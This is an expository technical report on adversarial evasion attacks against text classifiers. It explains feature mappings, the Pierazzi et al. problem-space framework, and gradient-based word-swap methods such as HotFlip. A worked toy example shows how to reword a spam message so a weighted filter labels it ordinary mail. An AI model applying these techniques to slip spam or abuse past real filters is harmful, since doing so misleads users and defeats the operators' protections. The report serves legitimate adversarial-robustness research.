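# Problem-space adversarial attacks on text classifiers: keeping altered documents plausible and unobtrusive

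## How text classifiers read documents, and what an attacker tries to change

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary messages, and retailers use them to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, count assigning library subject headings among the oldest tasks in the field, and Maron invented the naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic method, for this task in 1961.

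An adversarial attack on a text classifier is a deliberate change to a document that makes the classifier assign the wrong class. According to *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018), the earliest examples were emails from 2004 worded to get past spam filters.

A text classifier converts the document an attacker submits into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and computes with that vector. The set of real objects a system receives, here documents, is its problem space, and the set of vectors is its feature space. The feature mapping φ converts a document z into its vector x, so x = φ(z). A problem-space attack must produce an actual document z, such as an email, a review or a paper that a person can open and read.

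### From file to tokens

The feature mapping has several steps. Software first decodes the file's bytes into characters, which works only if it applies the right encoding (today usually UTF-8). For a PDF or a web page, a program must also extract the running text from the layout. Software then cleans the text. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay, 2024) lists the usual steps: removing punctuation and web addresses, converting everything to lower case, dropping stop words (very frequent words such as "the") and stemming, which reduces "attacked" and "attacking" to "attack". Not every system does all of this.

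A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. According to *Feature extraction*, a chapter in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, the library's default tokeniser keeps only words of two letters or more, so "This is a text document to analyze" yields six tokens and loses the "a". Adding or deleting an "a" therefore changes the document z but not its feature vector x.

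### One sentence as numbers

The scikit-learn manual uses a toy collection of four sentences: "This is the first document.", "This is the second second document.", "And the third one." and "Is this the first document?" Together they contain nine different words, so each sentence becomes a vector of nine numbers.

The simplest such vector holds word counts. The first sentence gets a 1 for each of its five words and a 0 for the other four. Researchers call this a bag of words, because word order is lost. The first and last sentences therefore have the same vector, although one is a statement and the other a question. Also counting pairs of adjacent words, such as "is this", distinguishes them but lengthens the vector from nine numbers to 21. A sentence with no words from the collection, such as "Something completely new.", becomes all zeros.

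TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, scales the counts down for common words. The library multiplies the count of a word t by

idf(t) = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1,

where n is the number of documents and df(t) the number of documents that contain t. "The" occurs in all four sentences, so its factor is ln(5/5) + 1 = 1. "First" occurs in two, and its factor is ln(5/3) + 1, about 1.51. The library then divides every number by the length of the whole vector, so that long and short documents become comparable. This last step ties the words together. If the writer replaces "first" with "third", a rarer word in this collection, the weight of "the" falls from 0.36 to 0.33 although nobody touched it.

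Embeddings represent each word, or word piece, as a vector instead of counting it. The vector is often a few hundred numbers long, and training sets those numbers based on the words that appear near the word in a large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, explain the idea with "ongchoi", a word that few English speakers know. A reader who sees it described as sautéed with garlic and served over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard described the same way, will guess that it is a leafy green. Training uses surrounding words in a similar way, so words with related meanings end up with vectors close together. The nearest neighbours of "sweet", for example, include "honey", "candy" and "chocolate".

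Here is the first sentence in all three forms. The embeddings are invented, and far shorter than real ones.

| Word | Count | TF-IDF weight | Embedding (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| this | 1 | 0.44 | (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) |
| is | 1 | 0.44 | (0.0, −0.3, 0.4) |
| the | 1 | 0.36 | (0.1, −0.6, 0.2) |
| first | 1 | 0.54 | (0.7, 0.3, −0.2) |
| document | 1 | 0.44 | (−0.4, 0.8, 0.5) |
| and, one, second, third | 0 | 0 | not in the sentence |

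With embeddings, x is the ordered sequence of vectors, which a neural network then classifies. Networks such as BERT, a language model that many classifiers build on, also adjust each vector to the surrounding words, so "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the device get different vectors. The tokeniser can split a word missing from the vocabulary into pieces that are in it, such as "lower" into "low" and "er", so the word is not dropped.

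The same edit can therefore move x far in one system and hardly at all in another. The manual compares "words" with the typo "wprds", which share no features if the features are whole words, but share four out of eight if they are pairs of adjacent characters.

### From vector to label

The final step is often plain arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a short film review that begins with complaints ("hokey", "second-rate") and then warms to the film. Six numbers describe it:

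| Feature | Value | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| words from a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 |
| words from a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 |
| "no" occurs (1) or not (0) | 1 | −1.2 |
| first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 |
| "!" occurs (1) or not (0) | 0 | 2.0 |
| logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 |

A learning algorithm normally sets the weights from documents that people have already labelled, but in this example the textbook supplies them. The classifier multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, 0.1, which gives 0.833. A fixed S-shaped function turns any such sum into a probability, here 0.70. Because this is above one half, the label is "positive". A sum of zero would give a probability of exactly one half, so zero is the boundary between the two labels.

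Hand-picked features like these are now rare, but logistic regression is still common. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) compares logistic regression and several other TF-IDF classifiers with neural networks on software fault reports. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), logistic regression on TF-IDF features reached 89.9% accuracy over six tasks, against 84.2% for a fine-tuned encoder (a BERT-type network with extra training on labelled examples). The comparison favoured the TF-IDF classifiers, because each was trained on its own task, while the encoder was trained on one general set that had no examples for some of the tasks. Other systems use a topic model, which reduces a document's word counts to shares of a limited number of subjects.

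The newest method is to prompt a large language model with the document and the possible labels. The operator must then derive a label from either the generated text or the probabilities of individual tokens, as *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) explains. Whether this works better than a fine-tuned encoder depends on the task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that encoders equalled or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks, at lower cost and with less delay. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models equalled or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, but were mostly worse on topic and genre. Language models released since then may do better, and these comparisons don't show how many firms use each kind of classifier. TF-IDF classifiers, fine-tuned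 encoders and prompted language models are therefore all plausible targets for an attacker in 2026.

### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack leaves a trained classifier unchanged and alters an input so that the classifier gives the wrong output. In the film review example, suppose the list of positive words contains "great" but not "terrific", and an attacker changes "the cast is great" to "the cast is terrific". The first feature drops from 3 to 2, the sum drops by 2.5 to −1.667, and the probability of "positive" drops from 0.70 to 0.16. The program now classifies the review as negative, although hardly any human reader would.

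An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, so a sports report may end up under politics or business. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. The two goals coincide when there are only two classes, as in spam filtering (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*).

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) divides evasion attacks accordingly. A white-box attacker has full access to the model. With the review classifier, such an attacker can read the weight 2.5 and see how much a positive word adds to the score. A neural network has no short list of weights to read, but a white-box attacker can compute a gradient, which gives the rate at which the classifier's error would grow as each number in x changes. Roth and colleagues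 note that one backward pass through the network is enough to rank all candidate edits this way. The ranking is approximate because it assumes that the error changes linearly near x and that the other features stay fixed when one changes. Usually neither assumption holds, but the attacks tend to succeed anyway.

A black-box attacker cannot see the classifier's internals but can usually submit documents and observe the outputs. The attacker can therefore delete or swap words one at a time and see how the output changes. This is easier if the system returns probabilities than if it returns only a label.

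Researchers summarise the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempted documents for which the attack reaches its goal. If an attacker tries 200 reviews and flips the label of 150, the rate is 75%. Including reviews that the classifier already had wrong inflates the rate, because they need no attack. More seriously, the rate doesn't measure how the altered text reads to people. Roth and colleagues judge that allowing any token to replace any other is the simplest approach and the most effective at reaching the attacker's goal. It is also very likely to produce ungrammatical text that has lost its meaning.

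### Pixels and words

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on images, where readers are less of a problem. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives the standard condition for that case. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example of x if

f(x′) = y′ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, y′ the wrong label that the attacker wants, and ε a small limit on the distance between the two images. The numbers in x are, near enough, the brightness values of the pixels. An attacker can raise one from 127 to 128 and still has a pixel, and the altered list of numbers is still a picture that a screen can show. (Strictly, digital brightness also moves in steps, but the steps are so fine that this rarely matters.) If ε is small enough, people looking at the picture see no difference.

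The film review's sum is 0.833 above the boundary, and each positive word adds 2.5. By the same reasoning, the smallest sufficient change to the first feature is therefore from three positive words to about two and two-thirds. But the attacker can only remove a whole word, and must then leave a gap or insert another word. Embeddings have the same problem. Their values can be finely adjusted, but a point halfway between the vectors of "great" and "terrific" usually doesn't correspond to any word. This is why, as *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* observes, gradient-based attacks don't carry over directly to text.

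*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) adds two further differences between text and images. People can see a changed word but usually overlook a small change to pixels. A single word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas a small change to pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Replacing "great" with "dreadful", for example, changes only one word but turns praise for the cast into criticism. If the attacker reverses enough of the praise in a review, the label "negative" becomes correct and the attack fails.

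Some definitions of adversarial text therefore include a human reader's judgment. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use two classifiers, the program and a human annotator. An altered document counts as adversarial if the program changes its label, the human does not, and the original and altered versions are close together in the features the human uses. Nobody has a formula for those features or for distances between them, so researchers have to show documents to people or use a substitute that a computer can calculate.

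The rest of this report is about altered documents that fool the classifier but that a reader will still accept. To be accepted, a document has to keep its meaning and look ordinary, as an example from Roth and colleagues shows. Their attacker wants a translation program to mistranslate "Save me it's over 100°F". Changing the figure to 102°F looks innocent but states a different temperature. "Save ffffff it's qqqqq over 102°F" would make anyone suspicious. "Save me it's above 100°F" keeps the meaning and looks ordinary, but it may not mislead the program.

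## Why a calculated feature change may match no real document

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can calculate which change to the vector x would flip the label, but then needs a document with the changed vector. Often no such document exists, or the only ones are gibberish. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, because the feature mapping φ only goes from documents to vectors, and the attacker has to get from a vector to a document. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the problem. Its experiments concern malicious Android apps, but it also applies the formalization to attacks on images, sound, PDF files and text.

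### An attack on the numbers alone

Take an invented spam filter that counts words and gives each a weight:

| Word | claim | your | free | prize | now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, adds a constant of −2.0, and labels the message spam if the result is above zero. "Claim your free prize now" scores 0.9 + 0 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.3 − 2.0 = 1.9, so the filter labels it spam.

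The attacker wants the filter to assign a target label t, here "ordinary mail". Pierazzi and colleagues measure the distance to that goal with an attack objective function,

f_t(x) = max h_i(x) − h_t(x), with the maximum over all classes i other than t,

where h_i(x) is the classifier's score for class i. The function gives the lead of the strongest rival class over the target, so the classifier assigns t when f_t(x) is negative. The filter has only two classes, and if the score for ordinary mail is fixed at zero, f_t is just the spam score. An attacker who wants a safety margin κ aims for f_t(x) < −κ instead.

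A feature-space attack looks for a feature change δ, a list of amounts to add to the numbers in x, that makes this function as small as possible:

δ* = argmin f_t(x + δ), subject to δ ⊨ Ω.

Here Ω is a set of constraints on the change, and δ ⊨ Ω means that δ satisfies them. In image research Ω is usually a norm ball, the set of all changes no larger than the limit ε. The attack succeeds if f_t(x + δ*) < 0.

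Suppose the attacker allows the word counts to change by 2 in total. "Prize" has the largest weight, so the calculation lowers its count by 2, and the score falls by 3.0 to −1.1. But the message contains "prize" only once, so its count would become −1, which is impossible in a real text. If Ω also rules out negative counts, the best change lowers the counts of "free" and "prize" by one each, for a score of −0.8. The attacker can produce that vector by deleting the two words, which leaves "claim your now".

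### Why φ has no inverse

The feature mapping φ, which turns documents into vectors, has no inverse because many documents can share a vector and many vectors correspond to no document.

The five words of the spam message can be arranged in 120 orders, such as "now claim your free prize" and "prize your now free claim". All 120 have the same word counts, so the attacker has some choice of word order. The three words left after the deletion have six orders, and one of them, "now, your claim", passes for English. But it sounds like a letter from an insurer and no longer offers a prize.

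The more serious obstacle is that no document can produce some vectors. Word counts can't be negative or fractional. TF-IDF weights are even more restricted, because the usual last step scales every vector to length 1. If the attacker changes only one weight, the vector will normally have a different length, so no text can produce it. If a filter also counts pairs of adjacent words, no document can have a count of one for "free prize" and zero for "free". With embeddings, the points between words don't correspond to any text either.

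Pierazzi and colleagues also ask whether φ is differentiable, meaning that a gradient can pass back through it to the input. An image network has no inverse, but it is differentiable, so the gradient still shows how to adjust each pixel. For software, φ is usually neither invertible nor differentiable. They group an attack on text with the image attacks because its features are word embeddings. This is right from the embeddings onward, since the network's output varies smoothly with them. But each word's embedding is looked up in a table, and a writer can keep or remove the word "prize" but can't reduce it slightly, so in this respect text is closer to software than their classification suggests.

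### What the edited document must satisfy

In the problem space, the attacker edits a document z. Each edit adds, removes or replaces something, and applying a sequence of edits T = Tₙ ∘ … ∘ T₁ one after another gives the altered document T(z). Pierazzi and colleagues place four constraints on the result. The examples in the last column apply them to the spam message.

| Constraint | Formal condition | In the spam example |
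| --- | --- | --- |
| Available transformations, 𝒯 | T uses only edits in 𝒯 | the attacker's program may only swap words for entries in a thesaurus |
| Preserved semantics, Υ | z and T(z) give the same result on every test τ in Υ | the message still offers something for nothing |
| Plausibility, Π | T(z) passes every test π in Π | a reader takes it for a message that a person wrote |
| Robustness to preprocessing, Λ | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every clean-up step A in Λ | a spelling corrector does not undo the edits |

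The account fits programs better than text. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so the authors instead run both on the same input and compare the outputs. A sentence has no output to compare, and the nearest equivalent is to ask readers what they understood. The authors already expect plausibility to need human judges in most domains, so for text two of the four constraints, preserved meaning and plausibility, depend on people.

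The preprocessing condition, A(T(z)) = T(z), is stricter than a text attack needs. Converting "Collect your reward" to lower case changes the document and so violates the condition, yet the filter counts the same words as before. The label only needs to stay wrong after the clean-up, that is, f_t(φ(A(T(z)))) < 0. Preprocessing can still defeat a text attack. A spammer who writes "pr1ze" fails if the mail system corrects spelling before it counts words. Pierazzi and colleagues add that features an attacker can change this easily are usually the first to be removed when somebody improves the classifier. Their example is a detector of malicious PDFs that turned out to rely on whether a file contained font objects.

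The four constraints form the set Γ. A problem-space attack searches for edits T in 𝒯 that minimize f_t(φ(T(z))) while T(z) satisfies Γ. Γ determines the feature-space constraints Ω, but it is usually stricter, because some requirements can't be expressed in the feature vector. For example, "Claim your now" is ungrammatical, but its word counts are all possible, and a filter that ignores word order has no feature for grammar.

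*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) replaces robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts" in the earlier list of constraints. The earlier paper had already used "artifacts" for leftovers of an attack that simple checks can find without machine learning, such as inserted program calls that do nothing. The new name therefore seems to shift the emphasis from whether a clean-up step would undo the edits to whether the edits leave a giveaway. In text, an edit can survive clean-up and still be easy to spot. For example, a mail system with no spelling corrector would leave "Pr1ze" unchanged, but the digit in the middle of the word is an obvious trace.

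The extended version keeps the side-effect features and the conditions for an attack to exist, both explained below. It reports tests on 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, while the original used about 170,000 from 2017 and 2018. It also adds a study of adversarial training, a defence in which the classifier learns from altered examples.

### Side-effect features

To make "claim your now" readable, the attacker has to add words. Suppose the filter gives "complimentary" a weight of 0.2 and "reward" a weight of 0.8. "Claim your complimentary reward now" reads well and keeps the offer, but it scores 0.9 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 − 2.0 = 0.2, which is still spam. This is 1.0 higher than the −0.8 predicted for the calculated change, because of the two added words.

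Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes to the vector side-effect features and write them η. The vector of the finished document is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η.

They compare η to a projection in numerical optimisation. The calculated point lies outside the permitted region, so the attacker has to move it to a permitted point. In the spam example, that move puts the message back on the spam side of the boundary, so the attacker needs another edit. Replacing "claim" with "collect", which has a weight of 0.1, lowers the score by another 0.8. "Collect your complimentary reward now" scores −0.6, and the filter lets it through.

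The side effects could also have helped the attacker. They come from keeping the document valid, which is unrelated to the direction of the gradient, so they may move the score either way. Suppose "gift" appeared mostly in family emails in the filter's training data and received a weight of −0.1. The attacker can then replace "free prize" with "gift", which already implies that the item is free. "Claim your gift now" scores −0.9, slightly better for the attacker than the calculated −0.8.

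| Message | Total change in word counts | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claim your free prize now | 0 | 1.9 | spam |
| claim your now | 2 | −0.8 | ordinary |
| claim your complimentary reward now | 4 | 0.2 | spam |
| collect your complimentary reward now | 6 | −0.6 | ordinary |
| claim your gift now | 3 | −0.9 | ordinary |

The same edit can have different side effects in different documents. Replacing "prize" with "award" in "the prize" changes nothing else, but "a prize" has to become "an award". The default scikit-learn tokeniser drops one-letter words, so the second replacement also adds a count for "an" without removing one for "a". Pierazzi and colleagues make the same point about software, where code added to two programs may need different supporting code in each.

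Their Android experiment shows how an attacker can manage side effects in practice. It targeted DREBIN, a malware detector that, like the spam filter, adds up weights, here for the components present in an app. The authors cut pieces of code from harmless apps, each containing a component that DREBIN associates with harmless apps, and inserted them into malicious ones. Each piece also had to include the code its component needed to work, which added other features. To estimate these side effects in advance, the authors inserted each piece into a nearly empty app and recorded the resulting features. They discarded pieces that looked malicious overall because the side effects outweighed the benefit.

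Every malicious app that came through the procedure intact got past the detector. The reported success rate of 100% excludes apps on which the code-editing software crashed. The software finished without errors on 73.3% to 89.5% of apps, depending on the detector and the safety margin, and those figures are closer to a success rate over all attempts.

Disguising spam is harder than disguising a malicious app in one respect. An attacker can place inserted code behind conditions that are always false, so the code never runs and the app behaves exactly as before. But a reader will see any word added to a sentence, unless the attacker can hide it.

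Pierazzi and colleagues give η = 0 for the one text attack they analyse, which misspells words or swaps them for similar ones. In the spam example, by contrast, η decided the outcome. The difference probably arises because η depends on what the attacker planned. Adding "complimentary" is a side effect if the attacker planned only to delete "free", but it is part of the intended change if the attacker planned from the start to swap one word for the other. Attacks that choose among whole-word swaps therefore avoid side effects in this formal sense, but they cannot make changes that no swap can produce.

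### When an attack exists

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when a problem-space attack is possible. Theorem 1 gives a necessary condition. If some valid sequence of edits fools the classifier, then a feature-space attack must exist as well:

if T(z) ⊨ Γ and f_t(φ(T(z))) < 0 for some T, then f_t(x + δ) < 0 for some δ ⊨ Ω.

The proof starts from the difference between the edited document's vector and x, which is a feature change. Ω allows every change that Γ allows, so this one counts as a successful feature-space attack. An attacker can therefore save effort by first running the calculation on vectors, which takes little computation, and giving up if it finds nothing.

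For text this advice is risky, because the result depends on how broadly the attacker defines Ω. Suppose the word counts may change by only 1 in total. The best available change removes "prize" and leaves a score of 0.4, so no feature-space attack exists. Yet "claim your gift now" and "collect your complimentary reward now" both evade the classifier, with total changes of 3 and 6. The theorem still holds, but its premise that Ω contains every change a valid edit can cause is false here. A norm ball suits images, but in text a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word and land far outside the ball, while adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning and stay well inside it.

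The same premise supports another of the paper's claims, that the most confident feature-space attack is always at least as confident as any problem-space attack. With the total change limited to 2, the best calculated score was −0.8. The document "claim your gift now" beat that score with −0.9, but only because its total change of 3 exceeded the limit.

The Android experiment also gives a reason not to judge attacks by the size of δ. The authors tested a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack did change more features, but the altered apps had much the same general statistics as apps altered to fool the ordinary version. One inserted piece of code can change many features at once. The authors conclude that feature-space measures had overestimated the protection from hardening.

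A very wide Ω has the opposite drawback. If it allows any vector, a single word with a non-zero weight is enough to push a linear filter's score below zero, and Theorem 1 rules out nothing. The condition is informative only if Ω includes every acceptable paraphrase and excludes most impossible vectors, and nobody has a formula for such a set.

Defenders can also use constraints. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, 2021) proposed adding artificial non-convex constraints, under which a point between two permitted vectors may be forbidden. This defence worked as well as adversarial retraining, though the paper doesn't deal with text. Word counts are already non-convex because they must be whole numbers, so no message can match the midpoint between zero and one occurrence of "prize".

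Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition. An attack certainly exists if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker can also turn every permitted feature change into a valid document:

for every δ ⊨ Ω there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

In the proof, the attacker sets the features one at a time until the vector equals x + δ*. This requires being able to change each feature without changing the others. Images come close to meeting this condition because a program can set each pixel separately.

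Visible text rarely meets the condition. In the spam message, the attacker can safely delete "free", "now" or both, but deleting only "prize" would leave "claim your free now", which is not a sentence. A corollary covers cases where the attacker has full control over only some of the features, and lets the search stay within those. That doesn't help here, because deleting both optional words leaves "claim your prize", which scores 0.4 and is still spam. Adding words is easier than removing them, since a message can always get longer, but it would take twenty extra copies of "gift" to bring the score below zero, and readers would notice. An attacker who can hide words from readers comes much closer to meeting the condition.

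A text can fail the condition of Theorem 2 and still be open to attack, because an attack needs only one suitable document, while the theorem requires a document for every permitted change. The spam message fails the condition, yet two rewritten versions of it evade the classifier. The condition is this strict because an attacker may not know in advance which edits would work.

If Ω contained exactly the changes that valid edits can produce, the two theorems would give a necessary and sufficient condition. But to define that Ω, the attacker would need to know every acceptable rewriting of the message, and could then run the filter on each one. For text, the theorems are more useful for identifying where the difficulty lies than for predicting whether a particular document is safe.

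### Three ways to search

Since the attacker can't calculate the right document directly, some form of search has to find it. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish three strategies.

A gradient-driven search starts in the feature space, where it works out which features should change, and then uses an approximate inverse of φ to find edits that change them. For the spam filter, the gradient is just the list of weights, so "prize" comes first, then "free", then "claim". But swapping "free" for "complimentary" lowers the score by 1.0, "claim" for "collect" by 0.8, and "prize" for "reward" by only 0.7. Replacing "prize" helps least, even though it has the largest weight, because its only good substitute has nearly as large a weight. A search that uses gradients therefore has to consider the replacement as well as the word it removes. Here the attacker needs all three swaps, since even the best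 two leave a score of 0.1.

A problem-driven search changes the document itself, often at random at first, and uses the classifier's responses to choose the next changes. One version, genetic programming, keeps the most successful variants and alters them further. The search needs no gradient, so a black-box attacker can use it, and every candidate is a real document. The drawback is the number of possible candidates. If four words in a message have ten acceptable substitutes each, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible versions, including those that keep some or all of the original words. With a hundred such words, the number has 105 digits, and the attacker can try only a tiny fraction of them.

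A hybrid search relies heavily on both gradient-driven and problem-driven methods. The text attack in the comparison is hybrid when the attacker has full access to the classifier, because it uses gradients to find the important words and then tries changes to them. Without that access, it ranks the words by deleting each in turn, which makes the search problem-driven.

The authors expect the strategies to differ in efficiency and effectiveness, but they leave the comparison to later work. Which step is slow also depends on the kind of object. In the Android experiment it was building the altered app, which usually took under 100 seconds but could take half an hour. An altered sentence takes almost no time to build, and the attacker can immediately compute its vector, including any side effects. For text, the slow step is checking whether people would still accept the sentence. An attacker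 who tries thousands of versions can't ask a reader about each one, so they have to rely on automatic substitutes for the reader's judgment.

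## Turning a feature change into words

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient g of the classifier's error with respect to a word's embedding, but a step along g almost always ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any word. Since 2016, researchers have proposed several ways to turn such a point into text.

An invented vocabulary of three words with two-dimensional embeddings is enough to compare most of these methods. The attacker wants to replace the current word, where the gradient is g = (−1, 2).

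| Word | Embedding | Distance from current word | Estimated rise in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| current word | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| word A | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 3 |
| word B | (1, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1 |

### Rounding to the nearest word

The most direct method moves the embedding along the gradient and then picks the word closest to the new point. From (1, 0), a step of length 0.2 along g ends at about (0.91, 0.18), which is 0.20 from the current word, 0.33 from word B and 1.23 from word A. The method therefore picks the current word again, which undoes the attack. The step must be longer than 0.28 to produce B, and longer than 0.98 to produce A. In any vocabulary, a step shorter than half the distance to the nearest other word leaves the original word unchanged.

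Longer steps tend to change too much. Many attacks borrow the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from image research, which computes

e* = e + ε · sign(g).

FGSM raises or lowers every number in every embedding by the same amount ε. Every word therefore moves equally far, whether or not it matters to the classifier, and an ε large enough to change one word will probably change many. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises nearest-word rounding because it treats all words as equally vulnerable and produces word salad. In an example from *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017), FGSM changed the predicted label to "Company", but the altered text was unreadable.

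Gong and colleagues (2018) reported much more favourable results in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*. They combined rounding with FGSM-like steps and with DeepFool, an image attack that repeatedly estimates the shortest way across the classifier's boundary. On film reviews and newswire stories, they reported producing high-quality texts that differed from the originals by only a few words. But they withdrew the paper two days after posting it, saying it lacked crucial details, so these results are weak evidence.

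Later tests by other researchers support the critics. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) compared the texts produced by six attacks on classifiers of restaurant and film reviews. They first tuned the attacks to lower the classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level, for example 90%, 80% or 70% on the restaurant reviews. Two FGSM-like attacks with rounding mostly produced word salad, and DeepFool with rounding produced incoherent sentences. Quality fell especially sharply between the 90% and 80% levels. Most of the attacks could push accuracy to 30% or below, but only by severely damaging the text. In 2018, *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* had already described attacks through the embedding layer as efficient but with a poor success rate.

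One way to limit the damage is to use the calculated points only as suggestions. The TYC attack, also in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, rounds the shifted embeddings to words, then inserts those words one at a time, starting at the most vulnerable position, so words the attack doesn't need to change can stay as they were.

The earliest of these attacks on text avoided plain rounding. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used the signs of the gradient, which show whether each number in the embedding should go up or down. They then searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose difference from the current word best matched those signs. In the two-dimensional example, the first number should fall and the second should rise. Word A does both, while word B only raises the second, so the method picks A even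 though it is far away. The method never takes a small step, so the edit can't be lost by rounding back to the original word.

The attack changed words in this way until the classifier's label flipped. On 2,000 film reviews averaging 71 words, it needed about nine changes per review and succeeded every time. However, the classifier had been trained on these same reviews. It labelled all of them correctly before the attack but only 78% of new reviews, so the result may not carry over to a classifier that generalises better.

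Nothing in the method keeps the text readable. One altered review begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", where "Excellent" replaced "I". A reader will still take the review as negative, so the edit is valid in this report's sense, but the sentence doesn't read as ordinary English. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

### Scoring every possible swap

An attacker can also leave the embeddings where they are and ask how much each available word would raise the error. Near the current word, the error J changes approximately linearly, so

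J(e_new) − J(e_old) ≈ g · (e_new − e_old).

For word A this gives (−1, 2) · (−1, 1) = 3, and for word B it gives (−1, 2) · (0, 0.5) = 1. The attacker chooses A and doesn't need to round anything, because every candidate is already a word.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea and was developed mainly for classifiers that read text character by character. Its main advantage is speed. A text of 20 words and a vocabulary of 10,000 allow about 200,000 single-word swaps, and HotFlip ranks them all from a single gradient instead of running the classifier on each altered text.

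The ranking favours distant words. Per unit of distance, A and B raise the estimated error by nearly the same amount, 2.12 and 2.00, but A's total estimated rise is three times B's because A is almost three times as far away. A linear estimate is also least reliable for distant words. Suppose the true rise in error is the estimate minus 1.5 times the squared distance. Then the true rise is 3 − 3 = 0 for A and 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 for B, so the attacker has picked the wrong word.

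HotFlip partly corrects for this by recomputing the gradient after each edit. It also uses beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of edits instead of committing to the best first edit.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the search on a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. Replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed one story's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when success required a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong label. When success required only 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

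In the same study, crowd workers labeled 600 stories, half of them altered. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the typos rarely hid the topic. But this measures validity, and a reader can identify a story's topic and still see that "mooP" is wrong.

Swapping whole words leaves no typos, but it can easily change the meaning. HotFlip therefore accepted a replacement only if it was the same part of speech as the original word and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the vectors point the same way). It also left stop words alone and ruled out other forms of the same word. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 texts, 2% of the film-review sentences it had labelled correctly. Some of the 41 are odd. For example, replacing "good" with "terrific" in an otherwise scathing review made the classifier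 call it positive.

Xu and colleagues got a very different result with HotFlip on film-review sentences, where a single swap lowered their classifier's accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%. The classifiers differed, which may explain part of the gap, but Xu and colleagues mention no limits on meaning or part of speech when they describe HotFlip in their comparison. The gap between 2% and a drop of almost 49 percentage points suggests that a strict meaning check would reject most of the successful swaps.

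HotFlip also gave evidence that success in the feature space differs from success with real text. Ebrahimi and colleagues used two methods to train their news classifier to resist attacks, then attacked it again with character swaps. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of the stories without special training, 87.43% after training on shifted character embeddings, which match no real text, and 69.32% after training on stories with actual character swaps.

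### Moving only towards existing words

Instead of jumping straight to a word, an attacker can keep the small steps but allow only directions that lead to words. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, call their version iAdvT-Text. For each word in the text, it takes the nearest words in the vocabulary and computes the unit vector d_k, an arrow of length 1, from the current word to each of them. The permitted changes are combinations

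r = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … ,

and the gradient determines the weights α. The largest weight identifies the word towards which the attack is pushing.

In the example, the arrows are (−0.71, 0.71) towards A and (0, 1) towards B. Multiplying each by g gives 2.12 and 2.00, so the two directions get nearly equal weights. If the attacker limits the overall length of the weight list to 0.2, the combined step ends at about (0.90, 0.24). This point lies on neither arrow and still rounds back to the current word. But the weight for A is slightly larger, so the attacker replaces the current word with A.

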